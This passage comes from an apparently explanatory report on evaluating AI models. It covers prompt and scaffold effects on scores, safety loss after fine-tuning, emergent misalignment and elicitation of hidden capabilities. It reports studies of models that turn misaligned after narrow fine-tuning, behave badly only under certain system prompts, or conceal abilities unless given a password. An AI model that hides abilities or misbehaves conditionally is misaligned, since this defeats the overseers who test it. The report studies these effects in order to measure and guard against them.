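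o3 Mini gained least, probably because it reasons before answering whatever the prompt says. On MedCalc, the test of clinical calculations, it led Claude by 34.0 to 21.0 percent with HELM's prompt. When the prompt asked for reasoning, Claude rose to 35.3 and o3 Mini stayed at 34.2. Most of the original gap evidently came from comparing a model that was reasoning with one that was not.

Other changes in the ranking are too small to trust. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini's 0.8-point lead became a 2.2-point lead for Claude, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Aali and colleagues also ran each test only once, and they picked each model's best prompt by its test scores, which inflates the result.

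The step-by-step prompt brought nearly all of the improvement. The average score across models and benchmarks was 60.5 with HELM's prompt, 61.4 with the new layout, 66.2 with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3 with the optimizers. The step-by-step prompt uses the same method for every model, so an evaluator can get most of the benefit from a better fixed prompt, without optimizing one for each model.

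### When developers choose their own prompts

Some leaderboards let developers supply the prompt for their own model, which gives them a way to raise its rank. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) studies this for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program such as a search engine can compare the texts' meanings. Many of these models accept a short instruction describing the task. MTEB, the main leaderboard for embedding models, uses one instruction per task, and developers can replace it with their own.

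Kostiuk and Enevoldsen used language models to generate about 40 reasonable instructions for each of 11 datasets, then tested them on six embedding models. When they gave bge-large its best instruction for each task and left the other models on their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When they gave one model its best instructions and all the others their worst, they could put any of the six first. Doing this requires control over every model's prompts, which nobody has on a public leaderboard but researchers often have when they compare models in a paper.

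Most of the models' published scores were above the median score across the instructions that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried. They call the selective reporting of a favourable prompt "prompt hacking" and note that it may be unintentional, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. A high published score could also mean that the model works best with the instruction its developers intended. On some tasks, however, the three BGE models' published scores were near the bottom of the range. All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to the prompt.

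### The same model in different scaffolds

Four papers from 2026 keep the model fixed and change the scaffold, which many developers call a harness: Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Dan, Da and colleagues' *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* and Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Each uses three scaffolds. The gaps in the table are between the best and worst scaffold for the same model:

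| Study | Models and tasks | Gap in score | Largest cost difference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 4 models, 445 software tasks | 2 to 9 points | 3 to 4 times the money (on 45 harder tasks) |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 642 software tasks | 1 to 8 points | 2 times the tokens |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 50 command-line tasks | 2 and 8 points | 40 times the tokens |
| Starace | 5 models, 86 research questions | 6 to 20 points | At least 1.8 times the money |

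An agent's score also varies when the same model and scaffold are run again. Liu and Han measured this variation while comparing three scaffolds on problems from SWE-bench Verified. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, a long system prompt and automatic shortening of the history. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13 percent of problems, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26 percent.

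A single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another in the first run of 445 problems. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some gaps are too large to be chance. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each response. When a response reaches the limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. The limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising it on the affected problems increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146. This fits the explanation, but the increase is not quite statistically significant.

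The best scaffold can also depend on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest problems, though by less than 2 on the larger set. However, *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven scaffolds on three models, and Hermes Agent had the highest average score with all three. The gaps between scaffolds still varied by model. Nanobot was 10.3 points behind the best scaffold with one model and 2.1 behind with another. Fine-tuning can make a model more dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lose up to 29 points in another, while base models vary much less.

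The gaps between scaffolds that Dan and colleagues report are small partly because the test was easy. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 96 to 98 percent of the problems in every scaffold, so their scores had little room to differ. Inkling, a weaker model, solved between 84.1 and 91.6 percent, depending on the scaffold. On the 51 hardest problems, it solved 21 in one scaffold and 32 in another.

Starace found the widest gaps, using GAIA, a test whose questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold alternates between reasoning and using tools. Another writes a plan and then carries it out, and a third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 14 points apart, or 28 points after Starace excluded attempts that hit a fault in Anthropic's interface. Most of the excluded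 attempts used the two structured scaffolds, so if they were on harder questions than average, 28 points overstates the gap.

The simple scaffold also had a web browser instead of the search tool and text editor that the other two shared. Opus gained about equally from both structured scaffolds, so the difference in tools may explain much of the gap. The result is good evidence that the software around a model can greatly affect its score, but weaker evidence that dividing the work between several roles helps. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but this was not true on the harder questions.

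### Why costs differ more than scores

At each step, a scaffold sends the model its instructions, its tool definitions and the conversation so far. In Liu and Han's tests, the instructions and tool definitions came to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved problem cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, but Claude Code's score was not detectably higher. Despite its shorter prompt, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, taking 141 steps per problem to Claude Code's 104. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8 percent more than the cheapest.

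Vats and Golev's fortyfold difference in token use is harder to interpret. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the scaffold Goose used 28,142 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million. Goose solved about half the tasks and took 18 turns on average, so its figure works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn. That is very little for an agent that must resend its instructions and history each turn, so Goose may not count all the tokens it uses. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in counting may contribute. Providers also charge much less for text they have recently processed, so using 40 times as many tokens may not cost 40 times as much.

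### Ranking models or ranking complete systems

A leaderboard can be reliable for choosing an agent and unreliable for comparing the models inside the agents. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured both kinds of reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. For a ranking of models, the formula is:

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_T + V_MS/n_S + V_E/(n_T × n_S))

- V_M is the variance between models, averaged over tasks and scaffolds.
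- V_MT is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks.
- V_MS is the variance from some models doing better in particular scaffolds.
- V_E is the remaining variance.
- n_T and n_S are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds.

With invented values of 1 for V_M, 2 for V_MT, 1 for V_MS and 3.3 for V_E, R is 0.64 for 50 tasks and two scaffolds. Adding more tasks can't raise R above 0.67, because V_MS/n_S stays at 0.5. Using eight scaffolds with the same 50 tasks raises R to 0.85.

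Hardy and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. The estimates for models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

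A customer who will buy the complete agent can use the ranking of systems directly. Someone who plans to put the model into other software needs results from several scaffolds, and has to check that each one works properly with the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold for a customer service benchmark contained examples from the benchmark, and they discarded its results. Liu and Han describe a scaffold that scored 19.1 percent when it was minimally connected to a benchmark and 73.4 percent when it was fully connected.

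### Separating the model from the prompt in a report

Testing models with a fixed prompt takes little effort and is easy for others to repeat. It measures how well a model performs with a prompt that nobody adjusted for it, which is useful to a firm that often changes models without rewriting its prompts. But a single prompt may suit one model by luck, so measuring robustness properly requires testing several paraphrases of the prompt.

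An optimized prompt gives a better estimate of what a firm could achieve with some effort. It is the counterpart of train-before-test, which gives every model the same fine-tuning. The result also depends on the optimizer, however, and giving every model the same optimizer does not make it work equally well for all of them. Evaluators can check this by trying each optimized prompt on the other models too, which Sadjoli and colleagues did not do. These scores are invented:

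| | Fixed prompt | Prompt optimized for X | Prompt optimized for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 82 | 78 |
| Model Y | 74 | 83 | 79 |

When each model uses the prompt optimized for it, X scores 82 and Y scores 79. But Y scores higher than X with every prompt in the table, and it comes out behind here only because the optimizer found a worse prompt for it. A firm should choose Y and use the prompt optimized for X.

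For a public leaderboard, the best default is a fixed prompt that lets every model reason, tested in several wordings. Anyone choosing a model for one product should also optimize the prompt for each serious candidate, with the same budget. To let readers separate the model from the prompt and the scaffold, a report should include:

- The score with the fixed prompt, the exact text of that prompt, and the range of scores over several paraphrases.
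- The score with the optimized prompt on questions the optimizer never used, together with the prompt itself, the optimizer, any model that criticised the answers, and the numbers of examples and candidate prompts.
- The results of repeating both the optimization and the test with nothing changed.
- The scaffold and its version, the tools, the limits on time and length, and whether the agent had internet access. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, also asks for the dataset version and a code that identifies the exact software environment.
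- The cost per solved task, counted in the same way for every scaffold.

Safety tests need the same details, since a system prompt can also change how often a model behaves unsafely.

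## Do safety results carry over to fine-tuned and prompted versions?

Developers usually test a chat model for safety before they release it. The results may no longer hold once customers fine-tune the model or give it a new system prompt. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model answer most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. But some fine-tuned versions are safer than the original, and others look safer on one test and less safe on another.

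### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned in 2023 that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews early experiments in which Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after fewer than 100 training steps on ordinary instruction data.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The rate started near 0 percent and rose to 85.7 percent in the worst case after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A similar amount of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 10 percent, so a customer who checked only general ability could easily miss the loss of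 safety.

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and then act on that. Fine-tuning on harmless data seems to affect mainly the second step. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3 8B using its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They averaged the activations for answers that complied with harmful requests and subtracted the average for refusals, which gave a "compliance direction". They also found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In the middle layers the two directions were almost perpendicular, so activations can move along one without moving much along the other. After fine-tuning on harmless data, harmful requests produced activations much further along the compliance direction, but the model still clearly distinguished them from harmless requests. The shift towards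 compliance makes sense, because in ordinary instruction data the assistant does what the user asks.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible first words of the answer, and calculated a margin:

margin = highest score of a refusal word − highest score of a compliance word

In the original model, refusal words outscored compliance words near the output, so the model refused. After fine-tuning, the refusal words still gained score through the middle and late layers, but the compliance words rose earlier and higher and stayed ahead. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the attack success rate without any training. Neither remedy should work so easily if fine-tuning had removed the model's ability to recognize harmful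 requests.

Guo and colleagues also tried to explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals more than knowledge. For each request, they calculated *g*, the gradient of the correct response's log-probability with respect to the weights. They then found the direction *v* (of length 1) in which the average of (*g* · *v*)² is largest. If this maximum is large, a small change to the weights in that direction strongly affects the response. In one part of the last layer, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples multiplied the maximum by 11.2 for refusals but only by 1.2 for science answers. Rofin and colleagues had linked a similar sensitivity to damage from fine-tuning in general. But Guo and colleagues measured the increase after fine-tuning, so it does not by itself prove that sensitivity caused the loss of refusals.

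Safety can fall unevenly during fine-tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3 8B as it trained on 5,000 harmless examples. The weights moved steadily in the direction that training on harmful data would have taken them, and hardly at all in the direction of extra safety training. During most of this movement, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. It then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. A check early in this run would have missed most of the decline. But Guo and colleagues found that 100 examples were enough to do serious damage, so customers can't assume that any fixed number of training examples is safe.

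### Measuring safety alongside capability

Studies of this problem are hard to compare because researchers choose different training settings, safety questions and judges. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the choice of settings should depend on what the fine-tuning is for. A customer fine-tunes a model to do a task better and normally keeps the most accurate version. Researchers should therefore measure the safety of that version rather than one trained with arbitrary settings.

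The team, at Canada's National Research Council, started from four small chat models. They fine-tuned each on a general instruction dataset and on four tasks with checkable answers: GSM8K's mathematics problems, ARC's science questions, the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, and a set of harder science questions called Science10k. They tried four LoRA settings for each and trained for five epochs (passes through the data). They tested safety with 1,840 harmful or unsafe requests from four collections, and a model called Llama Guard judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from the most accurate fine-tuned version:

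| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the initial chat model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

Most of the changes are small, and Qwen3 4B, which started out by far the least safe, became much safer on three of the four tasks. The two very high figures for ARC are misleading as a measure of safety. ARC's answers are single letters, and the Qwen models learned this format so thoroughly that they could no longer answer many safety questions properly and gave a letter instead. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

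The choice of safety benchmark could even reverse the result. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K raised its accuracy from 46 to 68 percent in the best version. At the end of training, the GSM8K versions gave far fewer harmful answers than the initial model on SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 requests in 44 risk categories, but more on a collection of 500 requests that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful. Both safety results are averages over the four LoRA settings, so a single unlucky training run can't explain the reversal.

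Results also depend on how safety is defined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge that checked whether a model complied with a request, regardless of the content of its answer. Compliance was generally more common than harm, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe general information. As Llama 3.2 1B trained on the general instruction data, it gave harmful answers less often, but its compliance rose overall.

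Reporting accuracy as well as safety makes it easier to judge proposed remedies. SafeLoRA adjusts the fine-tuned weights to preserve safety. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, its safest version gave harmful answers only 2.5 percent of the time, but its accuracy was 50 percent, barely above the initial model's. Another SafeLoRA version was 68 percent accurate and gave harmful answers 3.2 percent of the time, which is much better for a customer. On Science10k, however, SafeLoRA's most accurate version of Qwen3 8B was less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA's. The comparison also somewhat favours SafeLoRA's safest versions, because the researchers chose them by their scores on the same safety questions.

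In these experiments, safety usually worsened in the first or second epoch and then recovered, unlike in the run that Wang and colleagues followed. The reason is unclear, and the two groups used different data and safety scores. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring both the perplexity and the safety of a model's answers, which would expose problems like the one with ARC. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the fine-tuned task. Their evidence covers only English and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

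### Fine-tuned versions that people have published

In all these experiments, the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested versions that other people had published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They compared each with the chat model from the same family on 15 benchmarks. The table shows the change in percentage points for five of the versions, where a minus sign means a worse result:

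| Published version | Main purpose or training | Safety on harmful requests | Acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using content-safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions step by step | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, FC | Calling software tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |
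| Qwen3 1.7B, hh_harmful | Instruction data that is itself harmful | −2.7 | −18.6 |

A version's description is a poor guide to its safety. The version trained on content-safety data lost more safety than the one trained on harmful data. The tool-calling version scored much better on safety but also rejected many more harmless requests. A safety test that counts only refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

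The eight Llama versions had an average safety loss of 4.9 points, or 3.1 excluding the original base model, which had no safety training to lose. The four Qwen versions became slightly safer, by an average of 0.7 points.

These figures are rough because the answers were hard to judge. In a check on modified copies of the models, all three judge models agreed on only about 22 percent of answers. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. That makes the comparison fair, but a firm that deploys one of these versions with a different prompt may get different results.

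### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

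How often it happens depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team found a rate of 20 percent on eight questions it had selected for their interesting answers, but 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used the eight selected questions on four large models. They also fine-tuned a copy of each on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning on code at all. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned:

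| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The insecure copies scored 21 to 52 points below the secure ones. Secure code alone lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, so comparing the insecure copies only with the original model would have overstated the effect of the flaws.

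Fine-tuning on insecure code affects smaller open models less consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, each in two separate runs. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, became misaligned in both runs, and three other models did in one. Insecure code also lowered alignment more in the DeepSeek chat model than in its base model. On a scale from 0 to 10, the chat model's alignment fell by 3.1 and 4.4 points in the two runs, relative to secure code, and the base model's fell by 1.3 and 2.3. The 1.3-point drop was not statistically significant. Someone who fine-tuned and tested only the base model would have underestimated the risk for the chat version.

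Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried 13 fine-tuning datasets on eight open chat models. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, dangerous advice and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

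A rise from 20 to 60 percent, for example, is half of the largest rise possible, so Δ is 0.5. These are the averages over the datasets:

| Model | Shift in all eight behaviours | Shift in discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.207 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.170 |
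| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | −0.001 |

Model size does not explain this ranking, although Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. The two results are easier to reconcile given that all eight models here are below 200 billion parameters, the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein began to see consistent effects from insecure code. On the eight original questions, insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero across these models. Other data, such as incorrect financial advice, affected the smaller models more.

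The extreme scores warrant some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability and gave far fewer coherent answers, so part of its shift may be a loss of competence. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual design, the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, so it might be less resistant to a method that adjusts more of the model.

### Disputed causes

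One explanation of emergent misalignment is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training selects a helpful assistant from them. Giving users flawed code without a warning fits a malicious character better than a helpful one, so training on such examples moves the model towards the malicious character.

Costa and Vicente suggest that the model also becomes worse at keeping characters distinct. They had GPT-4o answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people. It chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore account for about half of the increase seen with insecure code. Scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably fall in any of their four models, so a general loss of ability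 is an unlikely cause.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute misalignment to excessive training. They found it in seven training runs. In five of these, an earlier checkpoint had already learned at least 90 percent of the coding task but was not yet detectably misaligned. Stopping early would therefore have avoided detectable misalignment in most of these runs. But early stopping isn't a complete solution, because the early checkpoint of Qwen3 235B behaved much like the fully trained one when the prompts were adversarial.

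Some of the differences may come from superficial features of the datasets. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to such features. A little retraining also seemed to reverse it, but this reversal largely disappeared when they controlled for response length. The original model matters too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned a fine-tuned model's answers to particular questions would be.

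### Safety under a different system prompt

A fine-tuned model can pass a standard safety test and still fail when the system prompt changes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. With a system prompt that asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 22.3 percent for a mixture with only 20 percent insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were under 2.1 percent without the system prompt and 31.2 percent with it.

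Dubiński and colleagues took models trained only on insecure code and retrained them on up to 10,000 helpful examples. The retraining was worthwhile because it made misaligned answers less common overall, but it did not reliably remove them. The models could look aligned on the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt resembled the original training data. A firm therefore can't infer from a clean result under one prompt that its own product, which uses a different prompt, is safe.

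Changing the system prompt can also affect a product even if its model has not been fine-tuned. In the Claude Code episode, Anthropic added a line to shorten replies, and it also lowered performance on one test. This effect had not shown up in weeks of earlier testing. It involved the quality of the product's work rather than its safety, but it is a good reason to repeat safety tests after each edit to the prompt.

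### Bias

A chat model's result on a bias test may not hold for its fine-tuned versions. Domingues and colleagues found that the average shift in discrimination scores after fine-tuning ranged from almost nothing for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B to 0.698 for Ministral. Fine-tuning on insecure code shifted the scores by 0.18 on average, even though it left the misalignment rate on the eight standard questions at zero. Some of this may reflect lost ability, because the scores are based on comparing answers with a reference, and a confused model can also give the wrong answer.

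These results don't show whether measurements inside a base model predict unfair outcomes in an application. Domingues and colleagues started from chat models and judged their written answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues came closer, finding that activations from the pretrained model also helped predict the alignment of answers after fine-tuning. But they predicted alignment in general, not unfair treatment of particular groups, and they did not study the models in real applications.

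Such a measurement also may not carry over to a prompted application. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution accurately and still fail to reproduce it in its own choices. A bias in the probabilities a model assigns could likewise be much weaker or stronger in what it writes. A firm that uses a model to screen job applications, for example, would learn more by testing the finished system on applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or ethnic group and comparing its decisions.

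### What published versions document

People who download a fine-tuned model usually have to rely on its model card, the page on which its maker describes it. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 versions of four small base models from Hugging Face. They used keywords to find 1,298 cards that discussed fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model check what each one documented:

| What the card documents | Number of cards | Share of the 1,298 |
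|---|---|---|
| The task | 1,067 | 82% |
| The training method | 1,060 | 82% |
| The training data | 362 | 28% |
| Any safety aims or measures | 147 | 11% |

The 147 cards are about 5 percent of all the versions collected. This probably overstates how many makers report safety tests, because a card counted if it mentioned any safety aim or measure, and some of these cards describe the version as refusing *less*. However, the keyword search and the language model could have missed some cards. For versions of the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the share was about 10 percent (324 of 3,353).

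Popular models appear to have much better safety documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found safety-specific fields for 75 percent of them. That sample includes original models from large developers as well as derivatives, and a safety field need not contain a test result. Many cards contain only a warning that the model may produce harmful content, without the test procedure or the failures observed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes the same pattern in 100 Hugging Face cards, which often mention safety evaluation but rarely describe it in depth.

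Chae and colleagues found that a model's popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how much its model card covered safety and governance, so download counts are almost no help to a customer judging how thorough the documentation is. The cards also often leave out which other models supplied training data or feedback, so a customer may not know which earlier safety results are relevant. A firm that wants to deploy a modified version will usually have to run the safety tests itself, whatever legal duties the version's maker has.

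## How do evaluators estimate what a model could do after others adapt it?

The original developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of the adapted versions exist, so it can't run safety tests on the exact version a firm will deploy, as the firm itself can. For dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems, developers therefore try to estimate the most that other people could get the model to do. Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or further training to bring out the model's best performance.

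A product test, by contrast, estimates typical performance, because customers care about the results they will usually get. A person with a harmful goal can discard failures and keep trying. A 5 percent success rate would make a product useless, but if a model succeeds at a harmful task at that rate, someone who can recognise a success has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one in 20 independent attempts.

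In the notation used earlier, a product test measures S(M, A_d, T), while a risk test estimates the maximum of S(M, A, T) within a budget B. Since a measured score is a lower bound on that maximum, a high score is good evidence that the model has the ability, unless the answers leaked. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the evaluator may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or a version that refused to try. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would have.

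Elicitation also matters when measuring typical performance, but the evaluator then has to copy the conditions of ordinary use. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that independent evaluators decide whether they are assessing typical performance or risk before designing the test. It suggests using average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk.

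### Choosing whom to model

An evaluator first has to decide who might adapt the model and what they could change. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives several examples in its guidelines. If someone might steal the weights or the developer might publish them, the test should allow for fine-tuning. If the weights are secure but the model will have many users, the test should still allow for clever prompts and tools, since users will try many approaches. The main cases are roughly these:

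| Who adapts the model | What they can change |
|---|---|
| A user of a closed model | Prompts, tools, the software around the model and the number of attempts |
| A customer whom the developer allows to fine-tune | All of these, and the weights within the developer's limits |
| An employee or thief with access to the weights | Anything their skill and computing power allow, including the refusals |
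| Anyone, once the weights are public | Anything, including with methods that other people invent later |

The budget also has to reflect the resources of whoever is adapting the model. The AI Security Institute considers technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. People don't always have all three. For example, an expert in the subject may write excellent prompts but be unable to fine-tune a model.

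Developers often promise to match the resources of likely attackers without saying what those resources are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 75 percent for this commitment. The framework lists fine-tuning, prompt optimization and groups of cooperating agents as methods, but it loses marks because it doesn't specify what resources it assumes attackers have or how much compute the developer will use for fine-tuning. Without those details, an outsider can't judge whether a model's low score on a test came after a serious attempt to raise it.

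### Raising the score without fooling oneself

Evaluators improve the prompts and tools by trial and error, so they need to keep the final test tasks separate from the ones they use for tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests exploring two to five tasks closely first, using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning, and saving the other 20 to 30 percent for the reported result. With 200 tasks, that might mean 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large collection needs a smaller share for tuning. Evaluators should also record each change they tried, its effect, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

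The next step is to look at why the model fails. METR sorts failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. Examples are refusals, a crash, or an agent that hands in its answer unchecked with plenty of time left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may cause trouble on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less will make more mistakes.

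Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should correct spurious failures even in the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success. Real failures still count as failures if the evaluators made a good effort to fix them during tuning. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 test tasks, refuses 12 and fails 3 because of crashes. Counting those 15 as successes gives a score of 55. This is probably too high, since the agent might have failed some of those tasks anyway, but it is safer for an upper estimate to be too high than too low.

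Evaluators have good reason to fine-tune a model when the people whose adaptations they are trying to anticipate could do so themselves, or when they suspect that prompts are not bringing out everything the model can do. METR recommends at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. This also makes it harder for a developer to get a favourable result by training a model to fail the particular test. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried different ways to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Train-before-test uses the same technique, but to give several models equal preparation rather than to find the most that one model can do.

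Strong elicitation can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model. If the model scores much higher on the tuning tasks than on the final ones, the evaluator may have fitted the prompts and tools to the tuning tasks. The model may also remember solutions from its training data. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark of known software flaws, but suspects that the result is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on flaws disclosed after its training data ended.

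The last step is to add a margin for improvements that come after the test. For example, a developer might set a danger threshold of 50 and measure a score of 42. If better tools and prompts raised similar models' scores by 10 points in the year after release, the projected score is 52, and the developer should not treat the model as safely below the threshold. METR wants evaluators to state that their margin is large enough and that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, and the evaluators later compare their projection with what happened.

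These rules are sensible, but METR described them in 2024 as informed guesses and had not yet done a full evaluation using this method. The size of the margin is especially uncertain because past gains from elicitation may not predict future gains.

### Which versions developers test

The system cards that developers publish with new models show how this works in practice. Two examples from September 2026 are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's card for Astra. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards. Both companies also test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

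| Version tested | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
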